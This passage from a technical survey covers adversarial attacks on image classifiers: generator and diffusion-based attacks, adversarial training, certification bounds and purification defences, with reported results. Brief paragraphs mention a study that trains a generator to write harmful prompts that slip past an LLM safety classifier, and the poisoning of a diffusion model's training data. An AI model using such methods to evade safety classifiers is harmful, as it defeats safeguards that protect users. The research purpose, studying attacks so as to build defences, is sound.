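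Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, set a much harder test. They trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest image that the generator could draw. This gave them a dataset in which every image has a known latent vector. Their attack can change each latent coordinate by up to 0.02, and it takes 50 steps to raise the classifier's loss. They compared training against this kind of attack, training against pixel changes of up to 4/255, and training against both, which adds the two losses together:

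max over δ of L(f_θ(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f_θ(g(w + λ)), y)

Here w is the image's latent vector, δ the change to the pixels and λ the change to the latent vector.

| Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Against latent changes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

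The table gives the share of images that each classifier got right. After training against this attack with the same generator, the classifier still failed on 72.5% of the images, so a fixed generator doesn't guarantee a successful defense. Lin and colleagues' attack keeps raising the loss for 50 steps, while Poursaeed and colleagues' stops at the first mistake. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the datasets also differ. Nobody checked the labels of the attack images, so some failures may be images that no longer show their original class.

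Latent training alone also gave almost no protection against pixel changes, so an attacker could bypass the generator and use PGD. Training against both attacks kept most of each benefit. Lin and colleagues did better against the latent attack with TRADES, a training method that separately penalises changes in the classifier's output. Applied to both kinds of change, TRADES gave 26.8% accuracy under the latent attack and 42.6% under the pixel attack, but only 73.2% on clean images.

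### Why latent training improves clean accuracy

Latent training often raises accuracy on clean images, which is surprising because adversarial training on pixel changes usually lowers it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) offers a good explanation. If a faithful generator produces a plausible image that the classifier gets wrong, that image is an ordinary test error. Training on it works like adding real data, but concentrates on images the classifier gets wrong.

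To keep the labels correct, each class had its own generator, which made the generator for 5s unlikely to draw a 6. Each generator also had an encoder, a network that converts an image into a latent vector, so the search for adversarial examples could start from real training images. The latent vector had ten coordinates, and the attack could change each by up to 0.3.

They also built a dataset with a perfect generator, which shifts, scales, shears and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts by known amounts. There, latent training reduced test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned generators fitted the data less well.

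This explanation suggests that a defender could beat a fixed generator by using better training data. A generator that draws only realistic images can't fool a classifier that labels all realistic images correctly, and better data brings the classifier closer to doing so. But a retuned generator can also draw crude or odd digits that people can still read, and more ordinary data may not help with those.

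*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdvMix, another way to keep the label fixed. It divides StyleGAN's latent variables into a part that determines the class and a part that doesn't. The attack changes only the second part, so it can change the image a lot without altering the label. For example, it might keep the pose and expression of one face and take the colouring from another, choosing the combination that gives the highest loss. Training this way reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21%.

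AdvMix requires knowing which variables can change without changing the class, which Gowal and colleagues acknowledge is rarely possible in general. In a later paper, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) add that AdvMix has to find latent vectors for the whole dataset in advance, which takes too much computation for large datasets, and that it can do worse than random mixing on unbiased data. Their method samples latent vectors directly and alters groups of StyleGAN's layers separately, so that the classifier trains on both coarse and fine changes.

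Some attackers in these experiments could search again against the new classifier, but none could retune the generator, whose weights stayed fixed. The results therefore don't contradict those of Dunn and colleagues.

### Keeping several generators

An attacker who has kept several versions of the generator may not need to retune it. In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li trained a generator that distorts CIFAR-10 photographs and saved copies of it at different points in training. They then retrained the target classifier on 5,000 of its images. Between 27.3% and 58.1% of new images still got past the classifier, compared with less than 10% for each of five perturbation attacks after similar retraining. Ding and colleagues found that images from different saved copies had different features, which may explain why retraining on one copy's images didn't protect well against another's.

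However, the threat is smaller than these figures suggest. The images are so distorted that people would often disagree about what they show, and many would not count as unrestricted adversarial examples. When Ding and colleagues retrained the classifier with the labels of the original photographs, it got only about 25% of the attack images right. They therefore added an eleventh class for attack images and counted any attack image that the classifier put in another class as a success for the attacker, even if it recognised a distorted frog as a frog. The experiment therefore measures how well the classifier detects these images more than how well it classifies them.

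### Training both networks together

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains a generator and a classifier together on text, though not quite in the way this problem requires. The generator writes examples in several languages, and the classifier learns to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. The classifier trains on the examples it got wrong, the generator learns to write harder ones, and the cycle repeats. The paper analyses this as a game with a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

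Even at equilibrium, the attacker could succeed 40% of the time, for example, and no change to the classifier would help. The defender also decides how the generator in this setup is trained, but a real attacker can use a different one.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one network to both classify and generate images. It uses an energy-based model, which gives each image a score, called energy, that is low for images resembling the training data. Training pushes adversarial images towards high energy, then teaches the network to bring them back near the clean images. But each adversarial image starts from a real one, so this training doesn't prepare the network for images that a separate generator makes from scratch.

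Adversarial training has mostly used diffusion models as a source of extra images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses their internal features, training the classifier to align its own features with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements to adversarial training across several datasets. The method uses the diffusion model to help train the classifier, not to generate new attacks against each updated classifier.

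A diffusion model can attack a retrained classifier without being retuned. *ScoreAdv* uses the target classifier's gradient at every denoising step, so the first image it makes after the defender retrains is already adapted to the new classifier. Training against it this way takes a lot of computation. Each image needs up to 6,000 runs of the diffusion network, so a round of 80,000 images could take 480 million runs. That is 200 times the number of passes in one of Dunn and colleagues' tuning rounds, and each run uses a much larger network.

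An attacker can also build the attack into the diffusion model's weights. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Beerens and colleagues, who poisoned a diffusion model's training data so that the model produces adversarial images without guidance from a classifier. As with a tuned GAN, the attacker would have to retrain the model if the classifier changed.

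None of these papers repeats Dunn and colleagues' experiment with a modern image generator, so nobody knows whether 30 rounds would end differently on realistic photographs.

### What would show that training is working

If the attack succeeded 80% of the time in every round, the game would have settled in the attacker's favour. The defender is winning only if new attacks become harder to find. One way to measure this is to count the tuning steps a fresh generator needs before half of its images are genuine successes. If that number rose each round, training would be helping, even if an attacker with enough time still succeeded.

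It would also help to save every generator and classifier and test each generator against each classifier. If the generator from round 5 fails against the classifier from round 6 but works against the one from round 20, the classifier has lost a defence it once had, and the two sides may be cycling through the same attacks and defences. If old generators keep failing and new ones need more and more steps, the defender is making progress. The tests should include generators not used in training, such as a GAN with a different design or a diffusion model, because the classifier might have learned to recognise only the patterns one GAN produces.

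All of these measurements need human labels, but not very many. Dunn and colleagues collected about 9,900 judgments to test their attack on a single classifier. If one person labeled 100 of the misclassified images from each of 30 rounds, that would be 3,000 judgments, enough to estimate the share of genuine mistakes in each round to within about 10 percentage points.

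## Can the set of allowed changes be widened without dropping every limit?

The set can be widened up to a point. Researchers have replaced the norm ball with larger sets that include warped, recoloured, blurred and relit versions of a photograph, and have trained classifiers that label many of those images correctly. For a few of these sets, they can also prove that the classifier's answer stays the same. But each set contains only variations of a known image or the outputs of one particular generator, so an attacker can use a different generator to make new images outside the set.

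Let S(x) be the set of images that the attacker may use in place of x. Adversarial training then searches S(x), instead of the norm ball, for the image with the highest loss. People must still give every image in S(x) the same label as x, and a computer must be able to search the set. The norm ball met both requirements easily, but they become harder to meet as the set grows.

### Warps, recolouring and weather

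The simplest way to widen the set is to choose a kind of edit and let the attacker pick its settings. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use an elastic attack that warps the picture:

x′ = Flow(x, V)

The displacement field V gives every pixel a small displacement, and the function Flow fills each position with the colour found at the displaced position. The attack limits the displacements to ε and smooths them so that neighbouring pixels move together. It then uses the classifier's gradient to optimise V, much as PGD uses it to optimise the pixels. The fog attack adjusts the settings of a program that normally draws random fog, and the snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. The optimised snow was lighter than heavy random snowfall but misled the classifier more.

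Training a classifier against one kind of edit gives little protection against another. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ pixel changes got 49.0% of images right under that attack but only 4.8% under warping. One trained against warping got 53.9% right under warping and 0.1% under ℓ∞ changes. They also trained a classifier on whichever of four attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring) gave the highest loss for each image. It withstood all four on 21.4% of images. However, this training multiplies the computation by the number of attacks, and the defender has to know the attacks beforehand.

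Kang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from attacks that defenders are asked not to train on. It consists of the elastic, fog and snow attacks, an ℓ1 attack (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), an attack on the compressed JPEG form of the image, and one that overlays striped noise. The score for each attack A is

100 × (the classifier's accuracy, summed over six strengths of A) / (the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves, summed over the same six strengths)

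and the overall score is the average over the six attacks. A score of 50 means that the classifier is, on average, about half as accurate as one trained for the attack it faces.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier with ordinary training scored 14.0 overall. The best classifier trained on ℓ∞ changes scored 42.3, and the best one trained on ℓ2 changes scored 50.7. Increasing the size of the ℓ∞ changes in training from 4 to 16 raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the overall score from 42.3 to 37.5. Past a certain point, training that improves results on the usual test can make a classifier less robust to attacks not used in training.

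All six attacks in the benchmark edit an existing photograph, so a good score is evidence of resistance to unfamiliar edits, but not to images made from scratch. Kang and colleagues preferred attacks that don't need a generator because they considered generators fragile. They call Song and colleagues' attack weak and say it used variational autoencoders, but it used a GAN.

### Distance as people see it

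Instead of listing edits, Laidlaw and colleagues try to include every change that people wouldn't notice. Ideally, S(x) would contain all images whose perceptual distance from x, meaning how different the two look to people, is below the threshold of noticing. Nobody can compute that distance exactly, so they use an approximation called LPIPS. It passes both images through a neural network, collects the internal values from each layer, rescales them into one long list φ(x), and measures the straight-line distance between the lists:

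d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

To check the approximation, they showed paid workers an original image and an attacked version for one second each and collected about 14,000 judgments of whether the two were the same. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, matched the answers best. Across attacks, the correlation between the average LPIPS distance and the share of pairs that people called different was 0.94. Because this correlation is between averages, LPIPS could still be badly wrong about a single image, and an attacker can search for such images.

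The attack on this set searches for an image x′ that maximises

(attack loss) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where λ sets the penalty for leaving the set. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the same search. The table shows the share of images that each classifier got right on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. The five attacks are ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recolouring, and an image counts only if the classifier withstands all five.

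| Training | Clean images | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Perceptual, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best earlier result against the five attacks without training on any of them. The gain was less clear on CIFAR-10, where the version that measures distance with the classifier itself withstood all four attacks on 21.9% of images, hardly better than training on those attacks directly. The AlexNet version reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for direct training.

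The results in the last column of the table are more worrying. Even the best classifier had only 2.4% accuracy against the perceptual attack, which searches the kind of set that the training was meant to cover. Laidlaw and colleagues defined a much larger set and trained on it, but their classifiers fail on nearly every image when an attacker searches that set thoroughly.

The perceptual set also differs from the unrestricted one. A bright sticker on an object is easy to see but doesn't change what the object is, so it belongs to the unrestricted set but not the perceptual one. The same is true of a newly generated 3 that looks nothing like any 3 in the test set. Raising ε until the perceptual set included that 3 would also let in images of other digits.

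### Sets learned from examples

Nobody has an exact formula for what dusk does to a photograph, but it is easy to photograph the same scene at noon and at dusk. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set from such pairs. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with two main parts. An encoder compresses the difference between the two images into a latent vector z, and a generator g(z, x) applies the change described by z to an image x. The learned set is

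S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Song and colleagues' generator draws a new image from z, whereas this one alters an image that it receives.

Wong and Kolter give two conditions for a good set. First, for every real pair, the set around the original should contain something very close to the altered version, so that the defender doesn't train on the wrong changes. Second, real changes should be likely when z is random, so that random samples make useful training data. They prove that a well-trained model of this type approximately meets both conditions. However, a set could meet both and still contain images that no longer show the original class.

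For CIFAR-10, they applied twelve severe corruptions, such as fog, blur and pixelation, to each training image and learned a set of allowed changes from the results. Half of the real corruptions have a latent vector shorter than 3.9, and three quarters have one shorter than 10.2. The table gives accuracy on clean images, on the twelve corruptions, on three corruptions left out of training, and under attacks that search the learned set up to those two lengths.

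| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against ℓ∞ pixel changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

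Training against the learned set gave the best results in every column except the first, where it nearly matched ordinary training. It also helped with the three new corruptions, though one was a blur and the training set already included four other blurs. The attacks in the last two columns use the same generator as the training, so, as in earlier experiments on training against a fixed generator, they don't cover fog that only a different generator could produce.

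### Proofs along a line between two faces

A proof has to cover the whole set, while adversarial training only searches it. Covering the set is difficult when it comes from a generator, because the generator turns a straight line in latent space into a sharply bent path among the images. Many provers enclose the possible images in a convex shape, which must contain every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If the set includes a face turned left and the same face turned right, the shape must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double exposure. The prover then has to show that the classifier is right about that image too, and usually can't.

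Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, follow the bent path itself. The networks they study are piecewise linear, so each layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments. Their system tracks this chain through the generator and then the classifier. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the system encloses runs of short neighbouring segments in boxes, which lose some precision but take far less memory. If every final segment and box gives the same answer, that answer holds along the entire path. If only some do, their lengths in latent space give lower and upper limits on the share of the path where the answer holds.

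They tested a classifier that recognises 40 attributes of faces, such as "bald" and "young". They found the latent vectors of one photograph and its mirror image. The points between these vectors produced pictures of the head gradually turning, which shouldn't affect any of the attributes. They proved that at least 32 of the 40 answers stayed correct for the whole turn. When they gradually added a moustache to a face instead, 30 answers provably stayed the same. The answer for "no beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, although a moustache may be a fair reason for that answer to change.

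The limits are tight, but they apply only to a line in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions. A latent vector slightly off the line has no guarantee. The proof also covers the generator and the classifier together, so an answer may change because the generator drew the face badly. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the system, called GenProve.

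Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, treat many visible changes in one framework by assigning each a direction in a generator's latent space. Their method needs a latent space with two properties, which they call independence and continuity. Roughly, moving along one direction should alter only one feature, and should alter it gradually. A certificate can then cover a stated amount of each change, but only if somebody has assigned that change a direction.

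### How far a latent certificate reaches

Randomised smoothing can cover every direction in latent space at once. The defender takes an image's latent vector z, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate many times, generates an image from each noisy vector, and lets the classifier vote on them. If a share p of the votes goes to the winning class, the winner stays the same for every latent vector within a distance

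R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of z. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. (In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite number of votes.)

The certified distance of 0.64 is small compared with the distance between two random latent vectors. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the difference between two independent coordinates has a variance of 2. With 128 coordinates, the squared distance averages 256, so the two vectors typically lie about 16 apart, and 0.64 is 4% of that. The certificate covers the same digit with a slightly different slant, but not most of the other ways to write it.

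Latent search can easily leave this region. On MNIST, Song and colleagues let each coordinate move by 0.1 without penalty. In a space of 128 dimensions, that allows a total distance of 0.1 · √128 = 1.13, almost twice the certified radius.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. Noise with σ = 0.5 already has a typical length of 0.5 · √128 = 5.7, half the length of a typical latent vector, so the classifier's vote includes images well outside the region the certificate will cover. As σ grows, the images differ more and the vote becomes less decisive. Wong and Kolter found this when they applied smoothing to their learned corruptions with σ = 3.19. The classifier gave a correct, certified answer for 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9, but for none at 10.2.

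They had chosen σ so that 10,000 votes could certify a radius of at most 10.2, and reaching that maximum required every vote to agree. They also suggest that the noise was too large for the learned set, and put the noise's typical length at about 23. With a σ of 3.19 and about 500 latent coordinates, that length should be closer to 70, while the full set has a radius of only 28. If the length was near 70, most of the votes came from images outside the set.

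*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies latent smoothing to concept bottleneck classifiers, which first decide whether an image has certain features that people can name, such as stripes, and then choose a class from those features. It also smooths over the features by flipping each one at random with a fixed probability. The resulting certificate guarantees that the class stays the same when up to a certain number of features are flipped, instead of when the change is within a certain distance. This guarantee can cover changes that should alter the class. If "striped" changes from no to yes for a horse, people may now see a zebra, but the classifier would be guaranteed to still answer "horse".

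These latent certificates depend on the generator. The defender needs the image's latent vector to take the vote, but an image from outside doesn't come with one, and the defender's generator may not be able to produce that image. A certificate also doesn't carry over to another generator, because the same z produces a different picture in each. Dunn and colleagues' attacker doesn't have to move z outside the certified radius, because tuning the generator's weights changes the picture that every z produces.

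### A limit for every classifier

Better training can't increase the certified radius indefinitely. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that if images come from a generator with a Gaussian latent vector, most of them lie close to an image that gets a different answer. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the generated images to any one class, then the share of images whose answer changes within a latent distance t is at least

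1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2)

For t = 2 this is 83%, regardless of how the classifier works. The theorem relies on the fact that in a high-dimensional Gaussian space, any region containing a sizable share of the points has a boundary close to most of the other points.

With more classes, the limit is stricter. If a generator draws ten classes and the classifier uses them equally often, the more exact form of the theorem gives

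10 · [ Φ(1.28 + t) − 0.9 ]

where Φ(u) is the share of a normal distribution below u standard deviations. At t = 0.64 this comes to 73%. At most 27% of such a generator's images could therefore have the certificate in the example above, even with the best possible classifier.

The theorem counts changes in the classifier's answer without using true labels. It therefore applies equally to a perfect classifier and does not show that the classifier makes mistakes. If one generator produces both 3s and 8s and its images change smoothly, some 3s must lie near the border where people start to see an 8, and the answer should change there.

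It also doesn't directly apply to a generator that takes the class as an input, as most of the attacks described so far do. A perfect generator given only the class 3 would produce only 3s, and a perfect classifier would label them all as 3. That breaks the condition that no class gets more than half of the images. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and call such generators non-smooth because they use a different function for each class.

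However, the geometric inequality behind their proof does say something about real mistakes in this case. Suppose that the generator always draws the requested class and the classifier gets a share e of its images wrong. The share of latent vectors within a distance t of a real mistake is then at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) + t )

If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the generator's images, at least 37% of latent vectors lie within a distance of 2 of a mistake, and at least 95% lie within 4. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% still leaves at least 61% within 4. That is only a quarter of the typical distance between two random vectors in 128 dimensions. This helps explain why latent search nearly always finds a misclassified image, without Song and colleagues' assumption that the classifier is almost linear. These bounds don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors at all on the generator's images, so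 they don't prove that defence is impossible.

Fawzi and colleagues must also assume that the generator is smooth to turn latent distances into changes to an image. In the simplest case, moving z by t changes the image by at most L · t for some constant L. If L is small compared with the length of a typical image, a small change to the pixels can alter the classifier's answer for most images.

They estimated L for generators with 100 latent coordinates. On CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that at least a quarter of images change class within a distance of 10% of a typical image's length. The measured distance for the adversarially trained classifier they tested was 0.8%, so classifiers in 2018 were still far below the theoretical limit. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) gave a practical method for computing an upper bound on L for some generators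 of this kind. This proven bound could replace the estimate, but if it were much higher than the true L, the limit on robustness would be correspondingly looser.

The theorem also applies to people, since they sort images into classes. If natural images came from a smooth generator with a very large latent space, small pixel changes would alter people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either human vision has this weakness or such a generator is a poor model of natural images. With 100 latent coordinates, the theorem predicts changes large enough for people to notice, so there is no conflict.

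### Promising an average

A defender could promise a low error rate over a distribution of images, including distributions somewhat different from the training data, instead of a guarantee for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a step in this direction by using learned sets like Wong and Kolter's in formal verification. The generator models a real-world shift, and the verifier checks whether any latent vector within a radius α changes the classifier's answer.

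The underlying theory guarantees only that, with high probability, the set contains an image within a small distance β of each truly shifted image. Verification therefore covers the generator's approximation of the shift. Covering the real images also requires the classifier to be stable over the distance β.

This is still a guarantee around known images. A more general one would bound the error rate on any distribution Q that is close enough to the ordinary distribution P. One simple version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of images:

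error rate on Q ≤ error rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

The total variation distance between two image distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of images. The images a classifier gets wrong are one such set, so no classifier's error rate can differ between the two distributions by more than this distance. This bound doesn't help against a generator tuned to fool the classifier. If a classifier gets 1% of ordinary images wrong and 80% of the generator's, the distance must be at least 0.79, so a guarantee that covered this generator could not limit the error rate to anything below 80%.

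Other measures of distance between distributions depend on how much the images have to change, so a slightly altered photograph can count as a small shift. These measures are less useful for digits drawn from scratch, which aren't close to the originals.

### When the promise is worth having

Defining the set of allowed changes lets other people test a defender's claim. They can search the set with stronger attacks, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their own classifiers, and a single wrong answer inside a certified region shows that the certificate or the software behind it is faulty. A claim that a classifier is "robust to realistic changes" is harder to disprove, because the defender can always reply that a particular change wasn't realistic.

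The value of the claim depends on who or what chooses the images. Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of light.

Adversarial training over this set raised accuracy at labelling the materials in a scene from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting the attack could find. Changes in sunlight aren't chosen to fool the classifier, so even a modest guarantee over such a set would be useful for a camera whose only problem is changing light.

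A person in front of a face-recognition camera has more freedom, but can't control every pixel. Allowing for changes in head position and lighting would cover some of what they can do, but not wearing patterned eyeglasses like the ones Sharif and colleagues made. Someone who uploads a file to a content filter can send the output of any generator, and certificates for altered versions of known photographs don't apply to it.

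## Can an image be cleaned before it is classified?

Purification passes each incoming image through a generative model and gives the result to the classifier. The method assumes that ordinary images lie close to what the model can produce, that attack images lie further away, and that moving them closer removes the attack. It removes much of the effect of small perturbations, but it also causes extra mistakes on ordinary images. It has done less well against the strongest attacks made with diffusion models, perhaps because an image made by a similar model is already close to what the purifier can produce.

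### Redrawing the image with a GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on ordinary images and use its generator G to redraw whatever arrives. For an incoming image x, the defender looks for the latent vector

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and classifies G(z*) instead of x. The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starting points and keeps the closest match. The usual setting is 200 steps from each of ten starts. The defender doesn't have to change the classifier or know which attack to expect.

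Taking more search steps can improve accuracy on clean images, but too many can reduce accuracy under attack. In one MNIST test, the attacker used a substitute classifier and changed each pixel by up to 0.3. With 25 steps, the defended classifier got 92.7% of clean digits and 79.6% of attacked digits right. With 400 steps, it got 98.7% and 93.3% right. With 1,600 steps, clean accuracy rose to 99.6%, but accuracy under attack fell to 90.8%. The generator had begun to reproduce some of the adversarial noise, so part of the protection comes from stopping the search early.

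Samangouei and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the classifier, the GAN and even the random starting points. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, four MNIST classifiers were 3.2% to 14.1% accurate without a defense and 91.6% to 98.9% accurate with Defense-GAN. On CelebA faces, the defended classifiers were 74.7% to 82.1% accurate with only two random starting points.

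The white-box MNIST figures look too good compared with the black-box ones. Under a simple one-step attack of the same size, the four defended classifiers were 95.6% to 98.9% accurate when the attacker knew everything, but only 88.4% to 93.6% accurate when the attacker had to use a substitute model. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can always ignore it. The white-box attack must therefore have been far from the best available.

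The likely reason is the search for z*. To compute a gradient through it, the attacker has to work back through all 200 steps, and Samangouei and colleagues present this as an advantage of the defence. They also report that one classifier's accuracy under attack drops from 98.8% to 94.7% when the search has only 25 steps, and conclude that a longer search is more robust. But 25 steps also give poor copies of clean digits, as the 92.7% above shows for another classifier, so the drop may have little to do with the attack.

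Redrawing one digit took about 0.7 seconds at the usual setting, while *AT-GAN* took 0.0002 seconds to draw an adversarial digit on different hardware. The defender may therefore spend thousands of times as long on each image as the attacker.

### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise,

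x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the step number t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, starting from x_t, and the classifier gets the result. The defender chooses t, and with it how much of the original image survives.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the effect of the attack but weak enough that the model doesn't draw something else. Diffusion models usually represent the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image on a scale from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale becomes about 0.063 per value. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the perturbation at each value. But the perturbation covers all 3,072 values. Its total length after mixing is 3.3, ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction, so somebody who knew the perturbation could still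 detect it easily.

To bring that ratio down to one, the defender would need to set a to about 0.08. This would reduce the picture's contrast to 28% of its original level and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, so few small details would survive. DiffPure therefore can't rely on noise alone to hide the perturbation. The denoising has to remove most of it by replacing fine detail with detail typical of ordinary images.

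### Why a generated image may need no cleaning

An attacker might search the latent space of the defender's own GAN, as Song and colleagues did with theirs, and find a misclassified digit G(z). Because the GAN can generate G(z) exactly, a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return the digit unchanged and the classifier would make the same mistake. A real search may miss z and return a somewhat different digit, which the classifier may then classify correctly. An imperfect search can also cause errors on clean images. With 100 steps and a single random start, the defended classifier got only 70.4% of clean MNIST digits right, compared with 99.7% for 20 starts.

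DiffPure makes random choices, so it would change even an image from its own diffusion model. If the model were perfect and the image were a random sample from it, adding noise and removing it would produce another random sample, related to the first. On average, the classifier would make as many mistakes on the purified images as on the originals. But an attacker sends only images that the classifier gets wrong. With little noise, the purified image stays almost the same, so the classifier probably still gets it wrong. With more noise, it becomes a looser variation, which the classifier may get right.

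Purification can still help in this case if it removes the classifier's mistake before it changes the image's true label. Song and colleagues argue that a small step in latent space changes the classifier's answer before it changes what the picture shows. If so, a small random step might change the answer back. The attacker can respond by looking for mistakes that persist after many such steps.

In practice, the attacker and defender will usually have different generators, and the attacker's may leave traces that the defender's model wouldn't produce. People could often tell Song and colleagues' generated digits from real ones. The purifier may remove a faint texture that the attacker's generator added, but if the classifier's mistake depends on the shape of a stroke, a purifier that keeps the digit readable will probably keep the stroke too. *AT-GAN* may leave more to remove than the other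 GAN attacks, because its loss keeps each digit close to one from an ordinary generator.

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN only against perturbations, so their results don't show how well it would work against digits generated from scratch. Most of the evidence on generative attacks comes from diffusion models.

### How diffusion-made images fared against DiffPure

*ScoreAdv* measured how much each attack's success rate against an Inception v3 classifier fell when DiffPure cleaned the finished images. S2I-FGSM is a perturbation attack that varies the image's frequencies while computing the gradient. The last column is the first minus the second.

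| Attack | Success before DiffPure | Points lost | Success after DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD (perturbation) | 94.2% | 51.2 | 43.0% |
| S2I-FGSM (perturbation) | 93.1% | 31.6 | 61.5% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 88.5% | 34.1 | 54.4% |
| AdvDiffuser (diffusion) | 89.1% | 33.4 | 55.7% |
| AdvDiff (diffusion) | 91.4% | 20.4 | 71.0% |
| *ScoreAdv* (diffusion) | 93.4% | 18.7 | 74.7% |

The two attacks that survived DiffPure best both use diffusion models, but the other two diffusion-based attacks did worse than S2I-FGSM. Using a diffusion model evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack will survive DiffPure. AdvDiffuser inserts PGD perturbations during denoising, which may explain why DiffPure removed more of its effect.

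Two details make the table harder to interpret. *ScoreAdv* compares its ImageNet images with originals, so they were probably blended with real photographs rather than generated entirely from scratch. It also targets a particular wrong class. If success after purification still means reaching that class, some images that no longer count as successes may have been assigned to a different wrong class.

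Hu and colleagues tested DiffPure on pictures generated from class names, using 48 combinations of stand-in classifier, target classifier and task. DiffPure made MI-FGSM, a perturbation attack, noticeably less successful. It usually weakened their own diffusion attack too, but by less. AdvDiff became more successful, which they attribute to its use of a diffusion model.

DiffPure's mistakes could also explain that rise. With a ResNet-50 stand-in, AdvDiff had succeeded only 4.9% of the time on exact classes and 1.8% on broad categories. If purification caused a few images in every hundred to be misclassified, the measured success rate would rise by several points even if the attack itself were no more effective.

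SD-NAE, another diffusion attack, also held up well. It changes the encoded description that guides the whole picture. Its pictures differed from their ordinary counterparts about 15 times as much as Hu and colleagues' did, as measured by LPIPS, the approximate perceptual distance, again with the ResNet-50 stand-in. Hu and colleagues suspect that some of its success comes from changing what the picture shows, which a purifier should not be expected to undo.

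They also found that spreading their attack over more denoising steps could weaken it, because the diffusion model may remove the adversarial changes as it generates the image. This may explain why the changes that survive are hard to remove. Those changes have already passed through the attacker's denoiser, and the defender's denoiser has learned from similar images to keep and discard much the same patterns.

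### What purification costs on ordinary photographs

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* reports error rates on clean photographs, which make its DiffPure results easier to interpret. The cleaning defences use Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training as their classifier, and the paper also reports that classifier's results without cleaning. ColorFool and NCF recolour a photograph, while the other attacks in the comparison use diffusion.

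| Images | Classifier alone | Classifier with DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| ColorFool | 17.8% | 33.8% |
| NCF | 27.4% | 39.6% |
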